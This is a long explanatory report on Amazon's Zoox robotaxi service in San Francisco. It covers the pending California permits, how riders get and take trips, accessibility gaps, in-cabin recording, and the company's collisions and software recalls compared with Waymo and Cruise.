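| NHTSA | An exemption (held since August 2025) | A commercial exemption (held since 31 July 2026) |
| DMV | Driverless testing permit (held) | Deployment permit (not held) |
| CPUC | Driverless pilot permit (held) | Driverless deployment permit (not held) |

Zoox said in August 2026 that rides in San Francisco would stay free until further notice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox to begin paid rides following first-of-its-kind regulatory approval*. A report in Entrepreneur that month that riders there were already paying is therefore wrong. On 6 December ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, still described Zoox as holding the two pilot permits and unable to charge in California.

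It is less clear how far Zoox has got with its applications. Transport Topics' *Zoox to Give Free Robotaxi Rides in San Francisco*, from November 2025, refers to an "application" to charge for rides, which California regulators had not yet approved. That may mean a filing with the DMV, whose permit has to come first, or be loose wording for the whole process. In July 2026, Levin wrote in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* that Zoox would need permits from both state agencies, and quoted the company as "working closely with regulators". Zoox is probably pursuing the permits, since its commercial exemption expires in 2028, but neither statement establishes that it has a formal request before the CPUC.

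### How long the remaining permits could take

Zoox has called getting permission to charge in California a "couple-month process", but Waymo's latest request took about seven months. Waymo asked the CPUC in January 2026 to let it serve a larger area, and the agency agreed on 14 August. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the DMV had approved the same areas the year before, so the seven months cover only the last stage of approval.

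The CPUC at one point suspended the request, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). The CPUC describes suspension as a common step that gives its staff more time for review and does not affect a company's existing permits. Waymo kept charging passengers in San Francisco during the suspension.

Waymo already held a driverless deployment permit and wanted approval of an updated passenger safety plan that covered more places and a new vehicle. Zoox needs its first permit to charge passengers in the state, and must get the DMV's approval before the CPUC's. But Waymo's request covered 18 counties, and Zoox could ask for San Francisco alone. CPUC staff might finish reviewing a smaller plan sooner, though they would have to consider a vehicle in which strangers may sit face to face with no employee on board.

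Cruise's first permit is a closer comparison. On 5 November 2021, the company became the first to ask the CPUC for permission to charge for driverless rides, and it received that permission on 2 June 2022, just under seven months later. Waymo's request in 2026 took about as long, so the agency's experience in the years between does not seem to have made the process much quicker.

If Zoox got its DMV permit on January 1, 2027, applied to the CPUC that day and waited seven months, it could start charging around the beginning of August. Two cases are not much to base a forecast on, and when Zoox said a couple of months, it may have meant only one agency's part of the process. But the requests in both cases spent more than three times that long at the CPUC alone.

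The wait for federal approval caused part of the delay. In December 2025, Jesse Levinson predicted that paid rides would reach the Bay Area during 2026, but said this depended on both federal and state approval (Fortune, 2025). The federal approval arrived at the end of July. Since then, only the missing state permits have kept the rides free.

### Is it sensible to give permission in stages?

One argument for California's permit system is that someone has to check whether the software can drive before a company offers it to everyone, and federal law did not require NHTSA to do that when it granted the exemption. Testing in stages lets the DMV find problems while a fleet is small. A company that wants the next permit has a reason to report those problems honestly, but it also has an obvious reason to play them down.

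Critics think California checks the wrong things. It is the only state to require a specific number of test miles, but its 50,000 miles is a tiny fraction of what research cited by Sidley suggests a company would need to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries, which is hundreds of millions of miles or more. Suppose good human drivers cause one injury per million miles and a robotaxi is twice as dangerous. Over 50,000 miles, the robotaxi would cause 0.1 injuries on average, so it would have about a 90 per cent chance of causing none and appearing safe.

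The mileage rule can still catch a vehicle that blocks junctions every day or brakes for shadows, because such faults appear quickly. It cannot measure the risk of rare harm, so the DMV has to assess that from the safety case, simulation and crash reports from larger fleets. The new requirement for a safety case therefore probably improves safety more than the mileage rule does.

The ban on fares is harder to defend as a safety measure. Charging a fare doesn't change the risk to the rider or to a cyclist in the next lane. The ban would make sense if it kept test fleets small, since each added vehicle costs money and earns none. But Zoox has expanded from three neighbourhoods to most of San Francisco without fares, and with Amazon's backing it can afford to do so for longer than a start-up could. The ban may therefore hold back small companies more than large ones.

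The ban on fares also helps show passengers that the service is a trial. People who pay for a ride may reasonably assume that the state considers the service finished, and they are less likely to assume this about a free ride from a waiting list. The CPUC also uses the deployment stage to examine a company's plan for protecting passengers, which explains why it wants to review the company before fares begin. But it already requires such a plan for the driverless pilot, so it has seen one from Zoox.

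Having two state agencies also duplicates some work. In the CPUC's recent proceeding, Zoox, Waymo and Tesla argued that the commission did not need to publish operating areas because the DMV already handled them. The commissioners required disclosure anyway but let their staff link to the DMV's information, according to Teslarati. That suggests the extra burden was modest here. Waymo faced a larger burden when it had to wait months for the CPUC after the DMV had approved its new areas.

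At least 26 other states have adopted less prescriptive rules, Ariel Wolf, a lawyer who specializes in self-driving vehicles, said in FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*. Steven Greenhut, in the R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), called California's government notorious for slow and bureaucratic permitting. The rules evidently delay companies, but Waymo was ready to go through the process and built up a large paid service in the state under the earlier version of this system.

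Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that federal officials seemed to be favouring mass deployment before there was evidence that the vehicles were safe. If she is right about NHTSA, the state's slower checks become more valuable.

### What San Francisco can and cannot decide

San Francisco issues none of the permits that Zoox needs, and the two it still lacks come from the state. National reports, such as PBS's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), often say instead that the company can charge once it has "state and local" approval. The city can ask the state to act. For example, after vehicles stopped during power cuts in December 2025, the CPUC invited comments on how this had affected police and fire crews. The city's transport agency, SFMTA (2026), filed a response, but the CPUC did not have to follow its advice.

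The city does have some smaller powers. According to Zoox's CPUC permit, local governments may prohibit commercial vehicles from loading or unloading passengers more than 18 inches from the kerb. Under the April rules, local emergency officials can also close an area to robotaxis, and a company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes of being notified. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a robotaxi breaks a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a potential danger, and the state still decides whether to restrict the company's permit.

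San Francisco has the most leverage over robotaxis at its international airport, which it owns. The CPUC's December decision lets each airport decide whether to allow them, so the city can set terms there that it could not impose downtown.

Cities can also regulate the places where companies keep their vehicles. Culver City, in Los Angeles County, announced in September 2026 that it was considering zoning rules for sites that charge, maintain or store fleets of three or more vehicles, according to MyNewsLA's *Culver City Eyes Regulations as Autonomous Vehicle Fleets Expand* (2026). Such rules could make it expensive to run a fleet nearby without regulating who may drive on the streets.

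Some local officials want more than this. San Diego officials called for greater control in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). They have a good argument, because cities run the buses and fire engines that get stuck behind stopped robotaxis, and they usually learn of troublesome junctions before the state does. But a ride from San Francisco can reach the next city in minutes, so requiring a separate permit for each city would be unworkable. A city could also use its permit to protect local taxi companies. Giving cities a right to request specific limits, with a deadline for the DMV to reply, would address much of the complaint and avoid both problems.

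A bill in Congress, the SELF-DRIVE Act, would stop states from restricting a driving system once its manufacturer had developed a safety case. Sidley described the bill's prospects as uncertain in May 2026. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that he expects the first federal standards for driving systems by the end of the Trump administration. If the bill became law before those standards were ready, Zoox might no longer need California's approval of its driving and would not yet have a federal standard to meet.

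## How to get a ride, and what it is like

To ride in a Zoox in San Francisco, most people must download the company's app, join the waiting list and wait for an invitation. Once Zoox admits them, they order trips much as they would from Uber. Visitors can also take a demonstration ride from the Rider Lounge, the company's downtown storefront, apparently without joining the list.

### The waiting list

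Signing up early does not guarantee an early invitation. Zoox said at the launch that it would admit people as it added vehicles, depending on their location, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Launches Robotaxi Rides in San Francisco* (2025). The Los Angeles Times reported that the company set no limit on how many people could join, so the list could grow faster than the fleet.

One early rider waited three months for an invitation. The rider, who is blind and reviewed the app in AppleVis' *Zoox, It drives. You ride*, had travelled from Oakland with friends in November 2025 and learned on arrival that the service was not open to everyone. The invitation came that winter. Zoox had far fewer vehicles then, so the wait may be different now.

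Only one person in a group seems to need an invitation, so the list is less of a barrier for people who know a member. After being admitted, the same rider took three friends on seven trips in a day.

### Ordering a trip

Riders can enter an address, place a pin on the map or pick a suggested destination, according to The Robot Report. The app highlights the areas where the vehicle can stop. If the vehicle cannot stop at the address, it drops riders off nearby and the app gives them walking directions.

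The app's search can be confusing. When the AppleVis reviewer looked for BART, the regional rail system, the app listed several results as "BART" with a distance beside each but no station names. A hurried rider could easily go to the wrong station.

The app then estimates the wait and assigns a vehicle. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) warns that this estimate is imprecise. Chloe Huu, who rode in Las Vegas, told Fortune (2026) that her estimated wait kept changing.

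Zoox asks riders to wait at the pick-up point until the vehicle has stopped, any earlier passengers have got out and the doors have closed. Approaching too soon can cause a delay. The rider then opens the doors from the app. On a street, only the kerb-side doors open, so nobody steps out into traffic.

### During the ride

The vehicle will not leave until everyone has fastened a seat belt and someone has tapped a start button on one of the four touchscreens. If a rider unbuckles on the way, the system alerts Zoox, whose staff can end the trip if the rider does not buckle up again. A motor may tighten the belts for up to 20 seconds when the vehicle tries to avoid a collision. This could alarm a rider who does not expect it, but the belts loosen if there is no crash.

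Each seat has its own screen, a cup holder and a wireless charging pad. The screen shows the route and arrival time and lets riders adjust the music and temperature. Huu told Fortune she liked being able to control both. There is no boot, so suitcases go on the floor between the benches. Zoox advises against holding a laptop or anything else heavy on your lap, because it could injure you in a crash.

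Weight sensors in the seats help tell adults from children and bags. The system can switch off the frontal airbag for a seat that seems to hold a child or a light object. An adult who sees the "airbag off" symbol should sit upright in the middle of the seat, and move to another seat if the symbol stays on.

Riders can reach Zoox's support staff through the touchscreen, the app, a phone number or a button above each row of seats. The overhead button is called the Emergency Call Button, but it connects to Zoox, not 911, the US emergency number. Staff can call 911 for a rider, but Zoox tells riders to dial it themselves if the emergency is life-threatening. Riders can also press "Pull Over" on the touchscreen. Staff then speak to them to confirm the request, and the vehicle stops at the first safe place, so it may keep driving for a while.

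At the destination, riders use the screen to open the kerbside doors, which close automatically once everyone is out. The app then asks for a rating. Zoox welcomes this feedback but forbids riders from running their own tests on the vehicle.

### Rides from the Rider Lounge

Zoox applied to open the lounge at 301 Sutter Street, near Union Square, according to CoStar News. Demonstration rides start there and go to places including the Castro and Zoox's partner restaurants, TechSpot reported.

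Neither TechSpot nor La Nación states whether visitors need an invitation, but the tourist Vita Shafiro rode the day after she first came across the lounge, which strongly suggests that they don't. A waiting list would be of little use to most tourists if it took weeks.

Zoox's 2025 manual describes "Concierge" staff in Las Vegas and Foster City who set up rides at fixed pick-up points for people not using the app. The lounge may work similarly. Lounge rides are less flexible than an Explorer's because they start from one address and go to a limited set of places, but they suit someone who wants to try the vehicle once.

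### Where the service runs

The service area grew in stages, and Zoox did not open each one to everybody at once.

| Date | Area | Who could ride |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | SoMa | Zoox employees |
| October 2025 | Parts of SoMa, the Mission and the Design District | Employees' friends and family too |
| 18 November 2025 | The same three districts | Explorers |
| Announced 24 March 2026, to start in spring | The eastern half of the city | Employees first, then Explorers |
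| Latest expansion, reported on 3 December 2026 | Most of the city | Explorers |

The eastern area stretches from the Marina in the north to Noe Valley and includes the Embarcadero, Mission Bay and Dogpatch, according to ABC7 News. It is unclear when Explorers gained access to all of it. By June, Zoox was taking lounge visitors beyond the original three districts, to the Castro and the Painted Ladies, but these were set trips and don't show that Explorers could order a ride from anywhere in the area.

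World Journal reported that the latest expansion added the Sunset, the Richmond, West Portal, Parkmerced, the Presidio, the Haight, Bernal Heights and Bayview. These districts matter more to residents than to tourists. Someone living in the Sunset can now take a Zoox downtown. Before this expansion, a typical trip to work or school on the western side started and ended outside the service area.

### Hours, waiting times and places off limits

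Zoox does not appear to publish operating hours for San Francisco. Zoox says in its 2025 guide for emergency crews that the robotaxi can drive day and night, but the company could still close the service overnight.

Heavy fog may also interrupt the service, because the vehicle may not drive in it. The Sunset and the Richmond, which face the Pacific, are among the foggiest parts of San Francisco, so riders there may lose the service more often than those downtown.

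There are no published average waiting times either. In March 2026 Zoox introduced features meant to shorten waits, according to CNA's *Zoox to widen US robotaxi footprint with San Francisco, Vegas expansion*. The larger service area tends to lengthen them, because if the same number of vehicles covers four times the area, the nearest one is about twice as far away on average. Zoox's national fleet barely grew between March and September, so waits in San Francisco have probably lengthened unless the company moved vehicles there from other cities. The extra vehicles it has promised therefore matter to anyone hoping to use Zoox regularly.

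Explorers cannot take freeways, because Zoox's vehicles must keep to streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less in San Francisco. Even the federal exemption's upper limit is 45 mph, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon’s New Robotaxi Looks Like a Toaster and Has No Steering Wheel*. The 25 mph limit also rules out the city's faster main roads, which may make some crosstown trips slower than in a taxi.

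Zoox does not serve San Francisco International Airport. Its first airport service opened in Las Vegas in September 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*). California's recent decision to allow airport trips removes one obstacle, but the airport is about 13 miles south of downtown. At a steady 25 mph, the trip would take more than half an hour even without red lights, so a useful service would probably need to use faster roads.

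### Space, company and motion sickness

Jesse Levinson, Zoox's co-founder, told Fortune in 2025 that the company's vehicle offers much more space than other robotaxis and is "dramatically more social" because friends face each other. The claim about space is easy to believe, but whether the seating is more social depends on who is riding. Four friends may like facing each other, while a person riding alone gains little from it, and two people who would rather look at their phones may prefer to sit side by side.

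Because the seats face each other, half of a full group rides backwards. Some people who tested the vehicle reported that this gave them motion sickness, according to the Los Angeles Times. Riders facing backwards cannot see turns or stops coming, so they have a harder time bracing.

A rider who chooses a forward-facing seat may still end up facing backwards, because the vehicle can change its direction of travel during the trip, according to Zoox's manual. If it drives into a dead end and leaves the other way, the rider will face backwards and must stay belted in until the next stop. Someone who gets carsick easily might do better in a car whose seats always face forward.

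Other first-hand accounts are mostly favourable. Shafiro said she had felt surprisingly good during her ride, and she later took another to the Castro. Med Trimidal, a retired electrical engineer who tried Zoox in June, said it was like seeing science fiction, though he found the absence of a driver disconcerting at first, according to Entrepreneur. These riders were trying something new, and Shafiro did not pay, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a commuter would feel after many trips.

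Zoox revised the cabin in June 2026 without changing which way the seats face. It added padding to the seats and headrests, larger cup holders and a touchscreen that is easier to see, according to The Next Web (2026). It also chose lighter colours, partly so that riders would notice a phone left on the seat.

### Children and groups

A Zoox carries up to four people, each with a separate belt. As of early 2026, young children could not ride. The AppleVis reviewer had promised a friend's three-year-old daughter a trip, but once they were in the vehicle, Zoox staff came on the line and said riders had to be at least eight. The girl and her mother had to get out.

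The 2025 manual is consistent with that age limit, since its booster seat advice covers children aged eight or older. Under the manual, parents are responsible for bringing a suitable seat and belting the child in. But the app let the group order a ride, and no one enforced the age limit until the vehicle had arrived. A clear warning at booking would help families.

### What disabled riders can and cannot do

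People who use a walker or a folding wheelchair can ride if they can move to one of the seats. The wheelchair goes on the floor, and Zoox warns that this may not leave room for a full group of four. Someone who has to stay in a wheelchair cannot ride, because every rider must sit in one of the vehicle's own seats and wear its belt. Travelling in a wheelchair would also require a ramp and a way to anchor the chair, and the manual describes neither.

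Blind riders can gain a lot from a vehicle with no driver to turn them away. Lucy Greco, a Bay Area accessibility expert who travels with a guide dog, has had drivers refuse to carry her when they saw the dog, although federal law forbids this. Evinced's *Zoox, accessibility, and the curb* describes her ride with the dog in a Zoox in Las Vegas.

She had trouble with almost everything else. The vehicle often stopped several feet from the kerb, and there was no grab bar to help her step in. Once inside, she waited for spoken instructions that never came. She found Braille only on the overhead emergency button, and when she touched it to read the label, she accidentally called Zoox's support staff. Evinced sells accessibility software, so it has a commercial interest in finding such faults, but anyone could check these specific problems.

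Kevin Chao, a blind rider who has used Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, ranked Zoox the least accessible of the three in Double Tap's *Blind User Reports Accessibility Gaps in Zoox Robotaxi*. Its touchscreens did not work with a screen reader, software that reads a display aloud, so he needed a sighted person to operate everything. Waymo's app gave him the direction and distance to the car, and he could make the car honk or play a tune. He had no comparable way to find a Zoox by himself.

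The AppleVis review contains nearly the same complaints and may well be by Chao, so the two accounts should not count as independent evidence. The reviewer adds that when a sighted friend once set the destination, the app gave the reviewer no way to hear or change it. The reviewer suggests putting every touchscreen control into the phone app. Blind riders already use their own phones with a screen reader, so Zoox could do this without rebuilding the cabin.

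Deaf riders can text Zoox's support staff, but they may have difficulty using the overhead button, which starts a voice call, and asking to pull over, because staff confirm the request through the cabin's audio.

The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF) accepts that self-driving vehicles could improve disabled people's lives. But it wants federal regulators to consider every type of disability whenever they write rules for these vehicles or update safety standards. It also wants states and cities to remain free to require more accessible vehicles, including for wheelchair users. These demands are for the whole industry, but they fit Zoox well because a company that designs a vehicle from scratch can include a ramp or spoken instructions much more cheaply at the start than after it has built a fleet.

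Chao sent Zoox his feedback, but the company does not seem to have replied publicly to these criticisms. The June update added a speaker and microphone at the doors, which could help a blind rider talk to staff from the pavement. It is unclear whether the touchscreens now work with a screen reader.

### Cameras in the cabin

A camera records the inside of the vehicle at all times, according to Zoox's manual, and the company records every call and text message to its support staff. Staff can watch and listen to the cabin live when they think it necessary, which is presumably how they noticed the three-year-old before the vehicle set off.

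Some of this monitoring is justified, because strangers may one day share these cabins and no driver is there to notice that a passenger has collapsed. But while a taxi driver can overhear a private conversation, Zoox may have a recording of one. The app also gives the company a record of where and when each member travels.

The 2025 manual tells riders that the camera is on. But someone deciding whether to discuss a medical appointment on the way home would also need to know how long Zoox keeps the footage, whether Amazon can use it and what the police must do to get it.

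## What has gone wrong: crashes, recalls and stopped vehicles

Between March 2025 and July 2026, Zoox filed five recalls, all for faults in its driving software. A recall is a formal correction of a safety defect, which Zoox makes by updating the software in its own fleet. None of the five filings records a death. The worst known injuries came from crashes in which motorcyclists ran into the back of converted test cars.

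| Fault | Event that led to the recall | Injuries | Vehicles | Whole fleet updated | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking hard without need | April 2024, Las Vegas and San Francisco | 3 people | 258 | 7 November 2024 | 13 March 2025 |
| Misjudging another car's path | 8 April 2025, Las Vegas | None | 270 | 17 April 2025 | 1 May 2025 |
| Moving off beside a fallen person | 8 May 2025, San Francisco | Minor, from the first impact | 270 | 21 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
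| Crossing lane lines near junctions | 26 August 2025 | None | 332 | 19 December 2025 | 22 December 2025 |
| Driving into heavy smoke | 20 June 2026, Las Vegas | None | 105 | 15 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 |

The first four vehicle counts include Zoox's converted test cars. Zoox had about 50 robotaxis in November 2025, so most of the 332 vehicles in the December 2025 recall were ordinary cars with safety drivers. The 105 vehicles in the smoke recall were all robotaxis.

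Most Zoox collisions do not lead to a recall. The California DMV (2026) lists 41 Zoox collisions in the state during 2025, or about one every nine days. Companies testing self-driving vehicles must report any collision that damages property or hurts someone, whoever caused it. The list includes both robotaxis and test cars. Four of the 41 collisions happened after the public rides began.

### A cyclist and a car door

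On 4 April 2025, an empty robotaxi and a cyclist on an electric bike collided at 11th and Bryant streets, in South of Market. Zoox (2025) told the DMV that both had been waiting at a red light, and that the cyclist set off early, then veered left across the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard, but the bike hit its right side. The cyclist stopped briefly on the pavement, then rode away with no apparent injury. Nobody called the police.

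Zoox attributed the crash to the cyclist and filed no recall over it. The cyclist's account is not public. Government Technology reports that Zoox gave its video to regulators but declined to make it public.

The best-known collision since the public launch happened on 17 January 2026, near 15th and Mission streets. A robotaxi hit the driver's door of a parked 1977 Cadillac and injured the hand of its owner, Jamel Durden, a street-outreach worker. His manager told Mission Local (2026) that Durden later sought treatment and also had neck and back pain. The impact dented the Cadillac's door, smashed its window and cracked the robotaxi's glass doors.

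Zoox said that Durden suddenly opened the door into the robotaxi's path, and that the robotaxi detected the door and tried to avoid it. The manager told Mission Local that Durden was getting out of the car, but SFist (2026) quotes him telling the San Francisco Chronicle that Durden was shutting the door.

A vehicle travelling at 25 mph needs about nine metres to stop under firm braking, even if it reacts instantly. If the robotaxi was closer than that when the door opened, neither a person nor a computer could have stopped in time. But if the door had already been open for several seconds, the robotaxi had time to slow down or move over. Zoox's video would probably show which happened, but the company again gave it only to regulators. It announced no software change afterwards.

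Zoox's converted test cars have also crashed. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a report companies must send to NHTSA, describes an SUV swerving in front of a test car travelling at 16 mph in San Francisco that January. The crash caused a minor injury. According to Platform Aeronaut, another test car collided with an SUV while changing lanes in Santa Monica the next month, setting off airbags in both vehicles and causing a minor injury.

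### From a fallen scooter rider to a fleet-wide update

The recall of May 2025 began with a collision in San Francisco. On 8 May, someone riding an electric scooter ran into an empty, stationary robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move. It did not touch the rider, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which Zoox filled in.

When the robotaxi was stopped or moving at less than half a metre per second, its software could lose track of a person lying in certain places right next to the vehicle. The robotaxi might then drive off.

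Zoox stopped its driverless vehicles in every city while it investigated. It reported the crash to NHTSA the next day. Within a week, its engineers had found the cause, written an update and tested it in simulation, on robotaxis and on converted cars. The update then went through the company's safety clearance process from 15 to 20 May, while Zoox answered further questions from NHTSA.

Zoox's safety committee met on 19 May and again on 21 May, when it completed its review and decided to file a recall. Also on 21 May, Zoox installed the new software on every vehicle it was using on public roads and restarted the service. NHTSA received the filing on 22 May, two weeks after the crash and after the repair was complete.

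In a letter acknowledging the Las Vegas recall filed earlier that month, NHTSA reminded Zoox that it must submit eight quarterly status reports and that a company may not put a product with a known safety defect into commerce before fixing it.

Zoox told NHTSA that the blind spot posed no risk at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts Zoox's remote staff, called tacticians. But in San Francisco, the robotaxi moved off just after the scooter hit it. Zoox did not explain in the filing whether the system detected that impact. Even if it did, a vehicle can start moving before a person has read the alert, so the software has to keep the vehicle still without waiting for advice.

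A Cruise robotaxi had already made this kind of mistake in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, after a human driver hit a woman and threw her into its path. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said they had not initially seen the part of the video in which the car dragged her. Cruise never resumed its driverless service in the city, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

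Zoox's mistake was less serious than Cruise's, but in both cases the software moved a vehicle without accounting for an injured person on the ground. It is troubling that Zoox still had such a fault 19 months after the Cruise crash. Unlike Cruise, Zoox stopped its fleet at once and has not been publicly accused of hiding what happened.

### Braking, prediction and lane lines

The oldest of the five faults took the longest to lead to a recall. On 24 April 2024, a converted Zoox car in Las Vegas braked hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist speeding up to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another converted car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, causing the motorcyclist to hit the car.

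Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) describes the first error as excessive caution about a cyclist in or near a crosswalk just after the light turned green. A sudden stop at a green light surprises whoever is behind, which is especially dangerous for motorcyclists because they have little protection.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May 2024. Zoox updated its test cars in July and its robotaxis in November, but argued that neither issue was a defect because both were unlikely and not severe. It filed the recall in March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position", according to the chronology it gave NHTSA.

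The agency concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, twice the number that had prompted the investigation. All four involved vulnerable road users (people outside a car, such as cyclists and motorcyclists), and three caused injuries. NHTSA closed the case after Zoox presented data showing that the update had solved the problem (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). Zoox also said that neither error had recurred since April 2024 or ever occurred on a robotaxi.

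Cars have continued to hit Zoox vehicles from behind, but that does not prove the fault returned. In October 2025, a converted Zoox car in San Francisco braked when an oncoming driver accelerated into a left turn, and the car behind hit it, causing a minor injury, according to Platform Aeronaut. The Zoox car was braking for a real hazard, so this was a different situation from the earlier fault. Rear-end crashes are also common across the industry. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 970 California reports from many companies and found that 27.4 per cent involved a rear-end crash with a stopped self-driving vehicle.

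In Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, a car edged out of a driveway towards a Zoox robotaxi's lane and stopped. The robotaxi's software had overestimated the chance that the car would keep coming and planned a path on that basis, which left too little time to avoid a collision. Nobody was hurt, and the robotaxi was empty.

Zoox found that the error occurred only above 40 mph. As a temporary fix, it restarted its vehicles after two days in areas with lower speeds and kept them off the faster Las Vegas routes until the update was ready. The 25 mph limit that NHTSA later set for San Francisco would also have prevented this error there.

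On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposite lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December, Zoox had found 62 cases of its vehicles crossing a lane line unnecessarily at or near junctions, or about four a week, none of which led to a collision, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025).

Some crossings happened because the software mistook vehicles waiting in a queue for double-parked ones and tried to pass them. Unexpected route changes and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking a junction caused others. An update on 7 November fixed only some of these problems, and Zoox completed the repair on 19 December.

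Public rides in San Francisco began on 18 November, between those two updates, so for the first month Zoox carried passengers with software that it knew could cross into oncoming lanes. It had stopped its whole fleet after a single crash in April and again in May, but the filing lists no such pause over the lane crossings. Other drivers have to notice a vehicle stopped in an oncoming lane to avoid hitting it, and opening the service a month later would have done little harm. Zoox could argue that the crossings were mostly minor and that it was already correcting them.

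### Smoke at a fire scene

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, before firefighters had put out cones. The robotaxi braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A tactician guided it backwards, and the firefighters then placed cones across two of the three lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) does not name the city, but IT之家's *感知系统缺陷导致车辆冲进火场，亚马逊召回105辆Zoox无人出租车* (2026), citing CNBC, places the fire in Las Vegas.

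This time Zoox filed its recall report before the repair was ready. NHTSA received the first version on 8 July, a week before the software update. In the meantime, Zoox strengthened its measures to keep vehicles away from active fires. The update improved how the software detects and responds to heavy smoke. Zoox left the report's space for the cause of the defect blank. The recall covers software in use since 23 April, so a spring update may have introduced the weakness, or Zoox may just have listed the version then on the road.

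Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* called the Las Vegas event the latest in a string involving self-driving vehicles at emergency scenes. Campbell (2026) noted in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* that NHTSA had recently urged companies to improve how their vehicles behave in emergencies. The agency did not treat the event as a reason to keep Zoox out of commercial service, since it put the company's new exemption into effect on 31 July.

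San Francisco's emergency officials can order robotaxis to stay out of an area, but the first crew to reach a fire has more urgent things to do than send that order. Until someone sends it, the software must recognize the scene from smoke, flashing lights and people in the road. If it fails, the robotaxi may block a fire engine or drive over a hose.

### Moving a vehicle that nobody can drive

If a Zoox stops in a bad place, no one can get into a driver's seat and move it, as someone could in principle with a Waymo car. A tactician first tries to guide it out, as happened at the fire. This works only if the connection, sensors and motors still work and the software can find a safe path.

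The next step is to send people to the vehicle. In Austin in July 2026, a driver rear-ended a robotaxi that had stopped for a pedestrian and a dog. Police and a Zoox response team came. When the robotaxi set off again, its bodywork made a noise, so it pulled over and a tow truck took it away, according to Platform Aeronaut. The passenger had felt "dazed" and asked for emergency services, yet the report classifies the crash as property damage with no reported injury.

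The robotaxi in the 2025 bike collision also drove itself out of the junction and parked before Zoox had it towed. Both vehicles were fairly easy to recover. A vehicle that has lost power in the middle of a junction must wait for a crew with wheel skates and a flatbed truck, unless police decide to push it.

Police and firefighters cannot switch off autonomous mode themselves, so they depend on Zoox's staff for most recoveries. This is reasonable when one vehicle has a minor fault, but it would work less well after an earthquake, when phone lines are busy and field crews are stuck in traffic.

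Another problem is that a rider may faint or fall asleep while the vehicle is working perfectly. A closed door and an occupied seat at the end of a trip should prompt Zoox's staff to check the cabin camera, but that may be too late for someone who has a heart attack in the first minute. None of the recalls involves an unresponsive rider, and Zoox has not published figures on how quickly its staff notice one.

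### Floods and power cuts

San Francisco's worst recent problems with stranded robotaxis involved Waymo. During a power cut that affected 130,000 customers in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed, some in the middle of the junction. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

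On 18 November 2026, downtown San Francisco received 58.7 millimetres of rain, the most for that date since 1918. At least five Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets. One passenger's car stopped at Fell Street and Masonic Avenue, and remote operators took half an hour to move it into the right-hand lane, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that another Waymo car was disabled and blocking traffic on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo suspended its service at about 11 a.m.

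Waymo stopped service earlier when the next storms approached. It suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, after talks with the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

It is unclear whether Zoox also paused that month. There is no known company announcement of a pause or report of a stranded Zoox. If the new exemption keeps the 2025 ban on driving in heavy rain and on flooded roads, Zoox should have stopped for at least the heaviest rain on 18 November, whether or not it announced this.

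There are no known reports of Zoox vehicles blocking streets during the 2025 power cut. But Zoox had far fewer robotaxis in the city than Waymo, so this is weak evidence that its software handles outages better. An outage can make many vehicles request help at once, and a small fleet puts less strain on remote staff. Outages will be harder for Zoox to manage as it adds vehicles and serves more of the city.

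### Frequent recalls: danger or quick correction?

eWeek's *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls 332 US Vehicles Due to Software Glitch* called Zoox's recalls "repeated safety failures" and contrasted the company with Waymo, which it considered much more stable. Zoox presents them as a sign that its process works. After the Las Vegas crash it said it had identified the root cause and updated every vehicle on the road, as Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall for 270 robotaxis following Las Vegas collision* (2025) reported.

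The number of recalls doesn't by itself show how safe Zoox's vehicles are, because a careful company that reports every fault will have more recalls than one that waits for regulators to insist. Zoox filed recalls within about three weeks of each crash in April and May 2025, but it resisted a recall over hard braking for months.

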